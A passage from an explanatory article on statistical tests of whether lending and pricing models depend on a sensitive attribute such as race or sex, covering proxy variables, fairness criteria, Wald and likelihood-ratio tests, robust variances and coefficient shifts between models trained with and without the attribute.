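# Statistical tests of whether a model's predictions depend on a sensitive attribute

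## What it means for a model to depend on a sensitive attribute

Banks, insurers and employers use statistical models to set prices and to choose among applicants. A *sensitive attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that should not, or may not lawfully, affect these decisions. Auditors use hypothesis tests to find out whether a trained model depends on one. Some tests compare a model trained with the sensitive attribute to the same kind of model trained without it. Others compare the model's predictions across groups without examining how it works.

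Discrimination law also covers both reasons and effects. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024), American and EU law forbid treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. They also forbid neutral-looking rules that put some people at a particular disadvantage without justification. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) reports that Colorado and New York State now require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate. It adds that the states' proposals specify test statistics but do not name the fairness criterion those statistics test. The omission matters because "the model depends on race" can mean at least three different things, and whether a model passes can depend on which one is meant.

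### A lending example

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of past loans to predict which applicants will have trouble repaying. Each past borrower has an *outcome* Y, such as the number of payments they missed. The bank also has *features* X, which are facts it knew before it made the loan, such as income, repayment history and postcode. Training produces a rule that turns features into a *prediction* Ŷ of the outcome, and the bank applies this rule to new applicants. The sensitive attribute S is 1 for members of a racial minority and 0 for everyone else. The *full model* is trained with S among its inputs, and the *reduced model* is the same kind of model trained without S.

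Leaving S out of a model's inputs, which computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness" or "blindness", does not prevent the model from using information about S, because a permitted feature may carry that information and act as a *proxy* for S. Where neighbourhoods are ethnically segregated, a postcode can reveal ethnicity. Names on a CV can reveal gender, and so can a browsing history, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes. Features can also act as a proxy together when none of them does alone, which is why *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies from complex ones. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither attendance at the school nor age reveals much about a person's sex on its own, but a former pupil above a certain age must be a man.

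A bank that deleted every such feature would misjudge more applicants of every race, because postcode and income may help to predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race.

### Reading a regression result

The simplest model for the bank is a linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum:

Ŷ = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × S

Each weight is a *coefficient*, the amount the prediction changes when its feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same. If b₂ is 0.6, the model predicts 0.6 more missed payments for a minority applicant than for a non-minority applicant with the same income.

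The bank estimated this coefficient from a sample of borrowers, and another sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. The *standard error* is an estimate of how much the estimated coefficient typically varies from sample to sample. Suppose it is 0.25, so that an estimate of 0.6 lies 2.4 standard errors from zero. The auditor tests the *null hypothesis* that the true coefficient on S is zero. If it were, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero, in either direction, in about 1.6 per cent of samples. This probability, 0.016, is the *p-value*. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is.

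Before looking at the data, the auditor chooses a *significance level*, usually 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. If the test's assumptions hold, the significance level is the maximum probability of a *type I error*, which is rejecting a true null hypothesis. Failing to reject a false one is a *type II error*. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a specified departure from it exists. If the true coefficient were 0.5 and the standard error 0.25, the auditor would detect the dependence only about 52 per cent of the time. Four times as many borrowers would halve the standard error and raise the power to about 98 per cent.

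A *confidence interval* shows the range of plausible sizes for the gap as well as whether it is statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval here, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.11 to 1.09. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95 per cent of samples. The bank's data are therefore compatible with a gap of about a tenth of a missed payment, which a lender might reasonably ignore, and with a gap of about one missed payment, which a lender might not.

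### Three questions in one

All this machinery applies to whatever quantity the auditor chooses to test, and the choice depends on what "depends on S" means.

**Does the output change when only S changes?** The auditor switches S in an application, leaves everything else unchanged and compares the two predictions. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives a formal version of this idea, in which an input influences a deterministic model if changing that input alone changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. In a linear full model, the change is S's coefficient. An auditor who can run a finished model at will can answer this question for that model without a hypothesis test. Sampling error enters when the auditor wants to know about the population behind the training data, or when the model's output is partly random.

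Randomness also makes it ambiguous whether a model depends on S. Suppose a model tosses a fair coin for each applicant and approves minority applicants on heads and everyone else on tails. For any given toss, switching S reverses the decision, but over many tosses both groups have the same approval rate. Tschantz suggests that holding the toss fixed fits a concern with individuals, while comparing the rates fits a concern with groups.

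Audits of large language models often take this approach, with a person's name in place of S. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured, and they conclude that an audit's verdict reflects its design more than demographic bias. A name is itself a proxy, and may suggest age or social class as well as race. The mortgage audit in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) uses a proxy further removed from S. It takes real American loan applications, never states the applicant's race, and varies the racial make-up of the neighbourhood while keeping the applicant's finances the same.

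In one sense, a model depends on a sensitive attribute if its predictions differ across groups, regardless of how it reached them. There are several standards for judging this, and they differ in which people the auditor compares.

- *Demographic parity* holds if predictions are statistically independent of S. For every number m, the share of people with a prediction of m or less is the same in each group: P(Ŷ ≤ m | S = 1) = P(Ŷ ≤ m | S = 0).
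- *Conditional demographic parity* holds if predictions are independent of S among people who are alike on stated legitimate factors. If the bank may take income into account, minority and other applicants with equal incomes must have the same distribution of predictions.
- *Equalised odds* holds if predictions are independent of S among people with the same true outcome. Among borrowers who went on to miss five payments, say, the two groups must have had the same distribution of predictions.

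In practice auditors often settle for comparing averages. Huang and Hooker do so for conditional demographic parity, on the ground that the major regulatory proposals do too. Equal averages are a weaker condition, since two groups can have the same mean prediction while one of them has far more people at the extremes. (A later section covers the tests themselves.)

The result of a test can depend on which factors are counted as legitimate. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, a well-known example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether to count department as legitimate is a judgement about admissions that no calculation can settle. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes the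 two ways to choose the wrong factors, using police decisions to frisk pedestrians in New York. A raw comparison of racial groups leaves out legitimate reasons for a frisk. But an analyst who controls for every recorded feature will include some that correlate with race and have no bearing on risk, and this can hide a disparity that ought to count. An auditor who counts every input of a reduced model as legitimate guarantees that the model passes, because two people with identical inputs always receive the same prediction.

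**Would the model weigh its other features differently if S had been available in training?** The idea comes from econometrics, where omitting a relevant variable from a regression distorts the coefficients of the remaining variables. If S helps to predict missed payments and postcode correlates with S, then the postcode coefficient in a reduced model, which omits S, will include part of S's effect. Adding S changes that coefficient. Huang and Hooker treat this change as direct evidence that the feature was acting as a proxy. The *coefficient shift* is the feature's coefficient in the reduced model minus its coefficient in the full model.

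Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, spell out the mechanism for insurance prices, and it carries over to the bank. If both models are the best possible predictors given their inputs, then the reduced model's prediction for an applicant with features x is an average of the full model's predictions for that applicant:

Ŷ(x) = Ŷ(x, S = 1) × P(S = 1 | x) + Ŷ(x, S = 0) × P(S = 0 | x)

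The weights are the probabilities that someone with features x belongs to each group. So a reduced model behaves as if it first estimated the applicant's race from the features and then used that estimate to make its prediction, though nobody programmed it to. The features can act as a proxy in this way only if both they carry information about S and the full model's prediction changes with S.

### Three cases in which the answers disagree

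A reduced model, which does not take S as an input, cannot respond to a change in S alone, so it passes any test that changes only S, however large its disparities are. Take the Adult dataset, a standard collection of 1994 US census records for 48,842 people. If a firm deleted the sex column to keep sex out of a model, the data would still include each person's relationship to the householder, with "Husband" and "Wife" among the values. Weerts and colleagues find that virtually all the husbands are men and virtually all the wives are women. A model that charged wives more than husbands would still pass a test that switches only the deleted column.

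**Income differs by group, and only income matters.** Suppose the expected number of missed payments is 10 − 0.1 × income regardless of race, with income in thousands of dollars, and the average income is 60 in the majority and 40 in the minority. In a large sample, the income coefficient is −0.1 in both the reduced and full models, so the coefficient shift is zero. The coefficient on S in the full model is also zero, because S adds nothing once income is known. Yet demographic parity fails, because the average prediction is 4 missed payments for the majority and 6 for the minority.

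Conditional demographic parity holds if income is a legitimate factor, but equalised odds generally fails. Borrowers who missed exactly five payments include majority members who had bad luck and minority members who had good luck. If luck and income contribute equally to the variation within each group, and both follow a bell curve, the average prediction for these borrowers is 4.5 missed payments in the majority and 5.5 in the minority, despite their identical outcomes.

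Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give an insurance example with the same structure and blame the parity standards. Their price depends on one permitted feature, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute in one insurer's portfolio. Under demographic parity, that insurer could not use the feature, while a competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could. They call such a rule "very problematic". Their argument is persuasive as long as Y is a fair measure of what the firm wants to predict. If past discrimination has distorted Y (for instance, because the bank used to charge minority borrowers higher rates, which made them miss more payments), a model that predicts Y perfectly will pass the old unfairness on, even if the coefficient shift is zero.

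**The coefficient shifts and everyone gets the same prediction.** Now let S be age, with S = 1 for borrowers under 25, and let X be the only feature, with X = 1 for borrowers who have taken a budgeting course. In the full model, taking the course lowers missed payments by one and being young raises them by two. Three quarters of the people who took the course are young, compared with one quarter of those who didn't, so the slope of S on X is 0.5. The reduced model's coefficient on the course is −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so its prediction is the same whether or not a borrower took the course.

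Suppose older borrowers miss 3 payments without the course and 2 with it, while young borrowers miss 5 without it and 4 with it. Three quarters of the people without the course are older and one quarter are young, so they miss 3.5 payments on average. Among people with the course the proportions are reversed, and the average is also 3.5. The reduced model therefore predicts 3.5 for everybody. It cannot respond to S and it satisfies demographic parity perfectly, but the coefficient on the course has shifted from −1 to 0. Course-takers lose the credit they earned for taking the course because they are also more likely to be young.

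Lindholm and colleagues give an example in *What is fair?* in which the price varies between customers rather than being constant. Their full model is 2X₁ − 3S, where S is a continuous variable whose best guess from the features is (X₁ + X₂)/3. Substituting this guess for S gives a reduced model of X₁ − X₂. That price is independent of S in their example, so demographic parity holds. But X₂, which has no weight in the full model, now has a coefficient of −1 only because it carries information about S.

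One proposed remedy is to average the full model's predictions using each group's overall share instead of its share among people with the same features. If half of all borrowers are young and half have taken the course, the course again lowers the prediction, which becomes 3 with the course and 4 without. But young borrowers take the course more often, so their average prediction is now 3.25, against 3.75 for older borrowers. Removing the proxy effect has created a disparity that did not exist before. A firm therefore cannot assume that fixing one problem fixes the other, and an auditor needs to test for both to report on both.

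### Which feature is the proxy?

The omitted-variable reading seems closest to what people mean when they say that a model uses postcode "as a proxy for" race. Tschantz separates several things this can mean. The feature must have the *capacity* to recreate S, and the model must actually *use* the feature. One may also require that the model does not use S itself, or that the final predictions differ by group. A coefficient shift is meant to capture the more specific claim that the model uses the feature because S is missing, which Tschantz calls *substituting*.

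If a feature counted as a proxy whenever it could help predict a sensitive attribute, almost every feature would be one. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia. How well a feature predicts the attribute also varies with the population. A feature might correlate with race in the United States as a whole and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia.

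Substituting avoids the sickle-cell problem, because adding race to that model should barely change the coefficient on the genetic test. But Tschantz finds a flaw in using coefficients to detect substituting. Suppose two features, X₁ and X₂, are always equal to each other and to the outcome. A regression on either one alone gives it a coefficient of 1. With both included, any pair of coefficients that sums to 1 fits the data equally well. Ridge regression, a variant that penalises large squared coefficients, gives each feature 0.5, since 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1² + 0². An auditor who starts with X₁ and adds X₂ sees the first coefficient fall from 1 to 0.5 and concludes that X₁ was a proxy for X₂, while an auditor who starts with X₂ concludes the opposite from the same data. Lasso regression, which penalises absolute size, is worse because it may give either feature a coefficient of zero,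 and which one it drops can be unstable.

Even if the law specifies which attribute is sensitive, so that the auditor always starts from the permitted feature and adds S, that procedure doesn't determine what the result means. Suppose the bank has only a rough measure of income, and true income, which differs by group, drives missed payments. Adding S to the regression will then shrink the coefficient on measured income, because S acts as a proxy for true income and carries some of the information that the rough measure lacks.

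A rival definition applies to a single model rather than a comparison of two. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) look for any part of a linear model that is both associated with S and influential on the output. A part can be one weighted feature, a fraction of one, or a sum of several. They measure association by the squared correlation between the part and S, and influence by the part's variance divided by the variance of the whole prediction. A part is a proxy if both measures exceed thresholds chosen in advance.

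This definition gives the opposite answer in two of the cases above. Where only income matters, income can count as a proxy even though its coefficient never shifts, because it correlates with race and accounts for all the variation in predictions. In the budgeting-course example, the reduced model gives the course no weight, so nothing in the model can be a proxy, even though the coefficient has shifted by a full unit. Yeom and colleagues do let the auditor exempt an input whose use has a business justification, which would cover income, but the grounds for the exemption have to come from outside the data.

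### What domain knowledge must add

An auditor needs to know why a feature predicts the outcome. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whose definition Weerts and colleagues discuss, reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for features that predict well because the protected characteristic itself, or something it influences, drives the outcome. If women drive more safely than men and an insurer cannot observe careful driving, part-time work may predict fewer claims because it is more common among women. Relying on it would be proxy discrimination under this definition. The definition would not cover a hiring model that scores the vocabulary of application letters if education both widens vocabulary and weakens religious belief. The model could disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would predict qualifications through education, not religion. Both features correlate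 with a protected characteristic, so an auditor could not distinguish the two cases from correlations alone.

A feature also counts as a proxy for S only if some link between the two is known or assumed. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves, in a logical setting, that there is no proxy variable if the background knowledge does not mention the protected variable. A pattern in the sample is a poor substitute for such knowledge. In the Adult data, everyone born in Laos is recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but there are only 23 such people, too few to establish a perfect link. The EU's Court of Justice has also refused to presume that a country's citizens share one ethnic origin.

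Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) prove in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* that even a very large dataset cannot, in general, make these judgements unnecessary. They call a variable "resolving" if S influences it in a way that the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, as with choice of department at Berkeley. Discrimination is "unresolved" if S affects the prediction along some causal path that does not pass through a resolving variable. An analyst who has named the resolving variables and knows the complete joint distribution of S, the features and the outcome still cannot always determine from that distribution whether the best possible predictor shows unresolved discrimination, because two different causal structures can generate the same distribution, one with unresolved discrimination and one without. The bank's auditor therefore has to say, before running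 any regression, how race, postcode and income come to be related and which of those causal paths the bank may use.

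## The Wald test and its assumptions

In the linear regression above, the coefficient on S was 0.6 with a standard error of 0.25, so it lay 2.4 standard errors from zero. The square of that distance, 5.76, is the coefficient's *Wald statistic*. For any single estimate,

W = (estimate − null value)² / variance of the estimate

The variance is the square of the standard error, and the null value is the coefficient's value under the null hypothesis, usually zero. If the null hypothesis is true and the estimate is approximately normal, W approximately follows a *chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom*, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A standard normal variable falls outside ±1.96 five per cent of the time, so W exceeds 1.96² = 3.84 about as often. An auditor testing at the 0.05 level therefore rejects the null hypothesis when W is above 3.84.

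### A loan-approval example

Approval is a yes-or-no outcome, and lenders often model it with *logistic regression*, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Suppose a bank approved 40 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and let S be 1 for men and 0 for women. The simplest model is

log odds of approval = b₀ + b₁ × S

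The men's odds are 40/60 and the women's are 25/75, so the ratio of the two is 2 and the estimate of b₁ is ln 2 = 0.693. When sex is the only input, the variance of this estimate is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

1/40 + 1/60 + 1/25 + 1/75 = 0.095

The standard error is therefore 0.308, and W = 0.693² / 0.095 = 5.06, with a p-value of 0.025. The 95 per cent interval for b₁ runs from 0.089 to 1.297, which corresponds to an odds ratio between 1.09 and 3.66. The auditor rejects the hypothesis that approval is unrelated to sex.

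With more inputs, the software has to find the variance from the *likelihood*, the probability that a model with given coefficients assigns to the observed outcomes. *Maximum likelihood* estimation picks the coefficients that maximize this probability. If the log-likelihood falls steeply on either side of its peak, nearby values fit the data badly and the variance is small. UCLA OARC's *How are the likelihood ratio, Wald, and Lagrange multiplier (score) tests different*, a teaching page, fits a model of this kind to 200 students, predicting a high writing score from sex and from scores in reading, mathematics and science. The coefficient on being female is 1.806 with a standard error of 0.436, so W is 17.2.

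### Testing several coefficients at once

A characteristic with more than two categories needs more than one coefficient. Suppose the bank's linear model of missed payments has one coefficient for Black applicants and another for Hispanic applicants, each measuring a gap from white applicants with the same income. The hypothesis that the model doesn't depend on race now says that both are zero. The general Wald statistic handles this:

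W = (Hθ − c)′ (H V H′)⁻¹ (Hθ − c)

Here θ is the column of estimates and V is their covariance matrix, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. The null hypothesis consists of k equations, each with its weights in one row of H and its right-hand side in c. The prime turns columns into rows. If θ contains the intercept and the coefficients for income, Black and Hispanic, in that order, the auditor can test whether the last two are both zero by giving H the rows (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), with c as two zeros and k as 2. To test instead whether the Black and Hispanic coefficients are equal, the auditor uses the single row (0, 0, 1, −1).

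Suppose the gaps are 0.4 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.25, and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5 because both use the same white applicants as the baseline. Then W is 4.48, below the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.11. An auditor who ignored the covariance would add the separate statistics, 2.56 and 4.00, to get 6.56 and reject the null hypothesis. That sum counts the chance error in the white applicants' average twice. If the gaps had been 0.4 and −0.5, W would have been 13.0, because the errors in positively correlated estimates are less likely to have opposite signs than the same sign.

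Weighted sums of jointly normal variables are normal, so under the null hypothesis Hθ − c is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance matrix HVH′. Multiplying it by the inverse square root of that matrix removes the correlations and gives each component a variance of one. The result is approximately k independent standard normal variables. W is the sum of their squares, so it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. None of the k equations can be redundant, because HVH′ would then have no inverse.

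*CryptoCredit* (De Castro, Chen and Polychroniadou, 2020) uses this form for fairness testing. It puts the coefficients of a full model and a reduced model into one vector θ, so that a row of H can subtract one model's coefficient from the other's. It then treats the covariance between the two models' estimates as zero, although both models are trained on the same people's data.

### Independence, bias and sample size

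Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters each of the 200 loan applications twice. The estimate of b₁ stays at 0.693, but every count doubles, so the variance halves and W rises to 10.1. The p-value falls from 0.025 to 0.0015, although the data contain no new information. Real data can have a milder version of this problem when one borrower takes out several loans or one officer decides many applications. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the sample into clusters, such as branches, and estimate a variance that allows any pattern of dependence within a cluster. The clusters must still be independent of one another.

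The estimates must also be *consistent*, meaning that they converge on the true values as the sample grows. If they aren't, a larger sample can make a false rejection more likely. Suppose race has no effect on missed payments, but income is measured roughly, so the estimated coefficient on S converges on 0.1 instead of zero. With a standard error of 0.1, W averages about 2. With a hundred times as many borrowers, the standard error is 0.01, W averages about 101, and the auditor is practically certain to reject the true hypothesis that race has no effect.

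Large-sample theory usually justifies the assumption that the estimates are normal. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) summarises the theory for logistic regression, in which the estimates become normal around the true coefficients as the number of observations grows while the number of variables stays fixed. A lender that gives every postcode and occupation its own column may be far from meeting that condition. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, or five observations per feature, which a common rule of thumb would allow. For features with no effect, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 4.75, while classical theory predicted 2.66. Standard errors from ordinary software were also too small, never exceeding 4.5 for the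 feature they examined. In another simulation, the estimates were about one and a half times the true coefficients.

The likelihood-ratio test, another classical test, has the same problem. In the same setting, it rejected true null hypotheses 10.8 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level and 0.63 per cent of the time at the 0.1 per cent level. The simulated features were independent and bell-shaped, unlike real loan data, so these exact error rates won't carry over, but they show that thousands of observations can be too few for the test to keep to its nominal level.

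### The sandwich variance

The textbook variance for linear regression assumes that the errors have the same variance for everyone. Suppose missed payments have a standard deviation of 1 among 900 majority borrowers and 3 among 100 minority borrowers, and the average gap between the groups is 0.4. The textbook formula pools the two groups into an overall variance of 1.8 and gives the gap a variance of 1.8 × (1/100 + 1/900) = 0.02. W is then 8, and the test clearly rejects. But most of the uncertainty comes from the small, variable minority group. Keeping the groups separate gives the gap a variance of 9/100 + 1/900 = 0.091, and W falls to 1.8, which is too small to reject at the 5% level.

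The *sandwich variance* makes this correction for any set of features:

V = (X′X)⁻¹ (Σ eᵢ² xᵢxᵢ′) (X′X)⁻¹

X is the table of features, xᵢ is person i's features written as a column, and eᵢ is that person's residual, the actual outcome minus the predicted one. The two outer matrices are the "bread" and the sum between them is the "meat". A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of one person's error variance. The formula still works because the meat has a fixed number of entries however many people are in the sample, so the errors in these estimates average out, as King and Roberts (2015) explain in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the same formula as a special case of the sandwich formula for maximum-likelihood models.

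If the model is badly chosen, the coefficient on S can mislead even when its variance is estimated correctly. Suppose missed payments fall steeply with income at first and then level off, but the bank fits a straight line. If the groups have different incomes, the coefficient on S may partly reflect the line's poor fit. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) shows that the sandwich still gives correct large-sample standard errors, but the coefficients describe only the best linear approximation. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) argues that if the model is seriously wrong, its parameters are probably meaningless except as descriptive statistics. King and Roberts recommend treating a large difference between textbook and sandwich standard errors as a warning, and revising the model until the two roughly agree. That seems right for an auditor who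 wants to read the coefficient as the effect of race at a given income. An auditor who only wants the difference between two group averages can use the sandwich whatever the shape of the income curve.

The sandwich can also fail when a group is small. If there is only one minority borrower, the regression fits that person perfectly and the residual is zero. The formula then treats the borrower's outcome as free of error, so W can be enormous. Hansen (2025) proves in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* that conventional robust variances can fall arbitrarily far below the true variance. His alternative drops each observation or cluster in turn, refits the model and adds up the squared changes in the estimates. If the linear model is correct, this *jackknife* variance is never too small on average. With one minority borrower, dropping that person sets the coefficient on S to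 zero, so the variance is at least the square of the estimate and W cannot exceed 1. The auditor will then never reject, which is reasonable with so little data on the minority group.

### Null values at an edge and constraints that go flat

A coefficient on sex can be positive or negative, but a variance cannot be negative, so zero is at the edge of its range. An auditor might let the gap between men and women differ from branch to branch and test whether the variance of those gaps is zero. If the true variance is zero, the estimate will be exactly zero in about half of all samples. The test statistic then follows an equal mixture of zero and a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, a result that *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) traces to Herman Chernoff's work in 1954. The correct 5 per cent threshold is 2.71. An auditor who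 uses the usual 3.84 makes a type I error only 2.5 per cent of the time and loses power.

When several parameters are on the boundary of their allowed range, the mixture has more components. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) gives a two-parameter example in which the components with zero, one and two degrees of freedom have weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter. *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters* (2026) extends the theory to hypotheses in which only some of the parameters are on the boundary.

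The Wald test can also fail when the null hypothesis is a nonlinear equation, g(θ) = 0. The test approximates the variance of g(θ) using the derivative of g, and this approximation breaks down if the derivative is zero under the null hypothesis. *Wald tests when restrictions are locally singular* (Dufour, Renault and Zinde-Walsh, 2013) gives the simplest case. The equations θ = 0 and θ² = 0 are equivalent, but the Wald statistic for θ² = 0 is exactly a quarter of the one for θ = 0.

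The Wald test has the same weakness when it is applied to a product of coefficients, and such products measure proxy effects. In the budgeting-course example, the course coefficient shifted by 0.5 × 2, where 0.5 is the slope of S on the feature and 2 is the effect of S on the outcome. An auditor might test whether such a product is zero. If exactly one factor is zero, W has its usual distribution. If both are zero, W again has the distribution of a quarter of a chi-squared variable, and a nominal 5 per cent test rejects about once in 11,000 samples. *Wald tests of singular hypotheses* (2013) notes that in finite samples the test is also too cautious when both factors are close to zero, so it can miss weak proxy effects. When the hypothesis consists of two or more nonlinear equations, the test can instead reject too often. Dufour and colleagues construct a true null hypothesis under which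 W grows without limit as the sample grows.

### One hypothesis, several answers

Even when the derivative is not zero, the Wald test's conclusion can depend on how the auditor writes the hypothesis. The auditor can write the hypothesis that men and women have equal odds of approval in three ways: the log odds ratio is 0, men's odds divided by women's equal 1, or women's odds divided by men's equal 1. These three versions give different Wald statistics on the bank's 200 applications.

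| Null hypothesis | Estimate | Standard error | W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds ratio = 0 | 0.693 | 0.308 | 5.06 | 0.025 |
| Men's odds / women's odds = 1 | 2 | 0.616 | 2.63 | 0.10 |
| Women's odds / men's odds = 1 | 0.5 | 0.154 | 10.5 | 0.001 |

The Wald test can give different results for algebraically equivalent forms of the same hypothesis, so a firm that wanted to pass could choose the form with the larger p-value. When one form uses a ratio of estimates, the results differ because the ratio has a skewed distribution, which a single standard error describes badly. The difference shrinks in large samples for values close to the null. Linear changes, such as measuring income in thousands, do not affect the Wald statistic. *Wald tests vary with nonlinear transforms*, in Stata's manual, gives an economic example in which testing 1/β = 1.5 produces a p-value of 0.134 and testing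 β = 2/3 produces 0.052. Gregory and Veall, in *Formulating wald tests of the restrictions implied by the rational expectations hypothesis*, found in simulations that small-sample results were extremely sensitive to such choices. An auditor should therefore fix the form of the hypothesis before seeing the data. For logistic models, the log odds ratio is the natural choice because its distribution is usually closest to normal.

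### The Hauck-Donner effect

Walter Hauck and Allan Donner showed in 1977 that a larger disparity does not always produce a larger W in logistic regression. Their data can be treated as the bank's, with women's approvals fixed at 25 in 100 while men's approvals rise.

| Men approved, of 100 | Estimate of b₁ | Standard error | W | Likelihood-ratio statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
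| 91 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 66.4 | 99.1 |
| 99 | 5.69 | 1.03 | 30.5 | 142.0 |

W peaks when the bank approves 91 men and then falls. At 99 approvals, it is about the same as at 65. The standard error grows faster than the estimate because the variance includes the reciprocal of the number of men refused, which reaches 1 when only one man is refused. If the bank approved every man, the best estimate of b₁ would be infinite. Software typically stops at some large estimate with a far larger standard error, so W is close to zero and the test would miss the most extreme disparity possible.

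*On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) shows that in a two-by-two table like this one, the effect requires a log odds ratio of at least 2 (an odds ratio of about 7.4). Multiplying every count by the same number does not remove it. Gaps that large are probably rare between men and women as a whole, but they can occur in small subgroups or when a feature almost determines the decision. In a wine-tasting dataset that Yee re-examines, one coefficient is 21.5 with a standard error of 11,433. Its Wald p-value is 1.00, while a likelihood-ratio test of the same hypothesis gives 0.006. Yee gives a check that software can run after fitting a model, and notes that computing the standard error at the null value instead of at the estimate avoids the problem.

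### Likelihood-ratio and score tests

The Wald test has two classical alternatives, and a graph of the log-likelihood against a single coefficient shows how the three differ. The Wald test uses the horizontal distance between the peak and the null value. The *likelihood-ratio test* uses twice the vertical drop in log-likelihood from the peak to the null value. The *score test*, also called the Lagrange multiplier test, uses the slope of the curve at the null value, which should be near zero if the null value is close to the peak.

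| Test | Models the auditor must fit | W or its equivalent: sex in the loan example | W or its equivalent: mathematics and science scores, UCLA OARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | Full | 5.06 | 27.53 |
| Likelihood-ratio | Full and reduced | 5.16 | 36.05 |
| Score | Reduced | 5.13 | 35.51 |

The Wald, likelihood ratio and Lagrange multiplier statistics have the same chi-squared distribution in large samples when the null hypothesis is true. *The Likelihood Ratio, Wald, and Lagrange Multiplier Tests* (Buse, 1982) shows that they are identical if the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, so differences between them reflect how far it is from quadratic.

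The likelihood-ratio test is the better default for a logistic model. Its result is the same however the auditor writes the hypothesis, it is not subject to the Hauck-Donner effect, and fitting the second model it requires now takes little computation in most cases. UCLA OARC recommends it in most situations, and Yee ranks it ahead of both the corrected Wald test and the score test. If the bank had approved all 100 men, the likelihood-ratio statistic would have been 152.

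The Wald test still has two practical advantages. If the model is wrong, the ordinary likelihood-ratio test loses its chi-squared distribution, but an auditor can adjust the Wald test by replacing V with a sandwich or cluster-robust variance. An outside auditor can also compute W from just a firm's estimates and their covariance matrix, without seeing customer records.

### Models without ready-made standard errors

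Everything so far requires a θ with a definite true value and a V that describes how its estimate varies, but many of the models that firms use provide neither.

Penalised regressions such as ridge and lasso have coefficients, but the penalty biases their estimates towards zero, and the usual variance formula is for unpenalised estimates. Lasso also sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so the distribution of its estimates has a spike there and is not normal. Statisticians have developed corrections. *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models* (2015) derives a sandwich-type variance for a linear model with very many features, but the proof needs strong conditions, including a limit on the combined size of the coefficients.

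A tree ensemble, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, has no coefficient on sex. Sex may appear in some branches of some trees, with a different effect in each, and a slightly different sample could produce different branches. The predictions change in jumps, so the log-likelihood has no smooth peak whose curvature would give a variance.

A neural network's weights have no unique true values. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. Networks also often have more weights than training examples, so many different settings fit the data equally well and the matrix that should yield V has no inverse. Engineers commonly stop training before the likelihood reaches its maximum, so the weights are not the maximum-likelihood estimates that the classical theory assumes. For tree ensembles and neural networks,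 an auditor has to test something other than the coefficients, such as the predictions.

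## Comparing the coefficients of linear models trained with and without the attribute

Linear regression offers what tree ensembles and neural networks lack, which is coefficients with well-understood variances. An auditor can train a full model and a reduced model on the same people and test whether a feature's coefficient differs between them. Let X be the table of features, including a column of ones for the intercept. The two models are

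Full model: Y = Xβ + Sγ + error

Reduced model: Y = Xζ + error

and the coefficient shift for feature i is ζᵢ − βᵢ.

### Where a shift comes from

Least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every input. If hats mark estimates and e is the column of the full model's residuals, then Y = Xβ̂ + Sγ̂ + e, and X′e = 0. The reduced model's estimates are ζ̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′Y. Replacing Y with the full model's expression for it gives

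ζ̂ = β̂ + (X′X)⁻¹X′S × γ̂

The factor (X′X)⁻¹X′S is the set of coefficients that least squares produces when it predicts S from the features. If δ̂ᵢ is feature i's coefficient in that regression, then

ζ̂ᵢ − β̂ᵢ = δ̂ᵢ × γ̂

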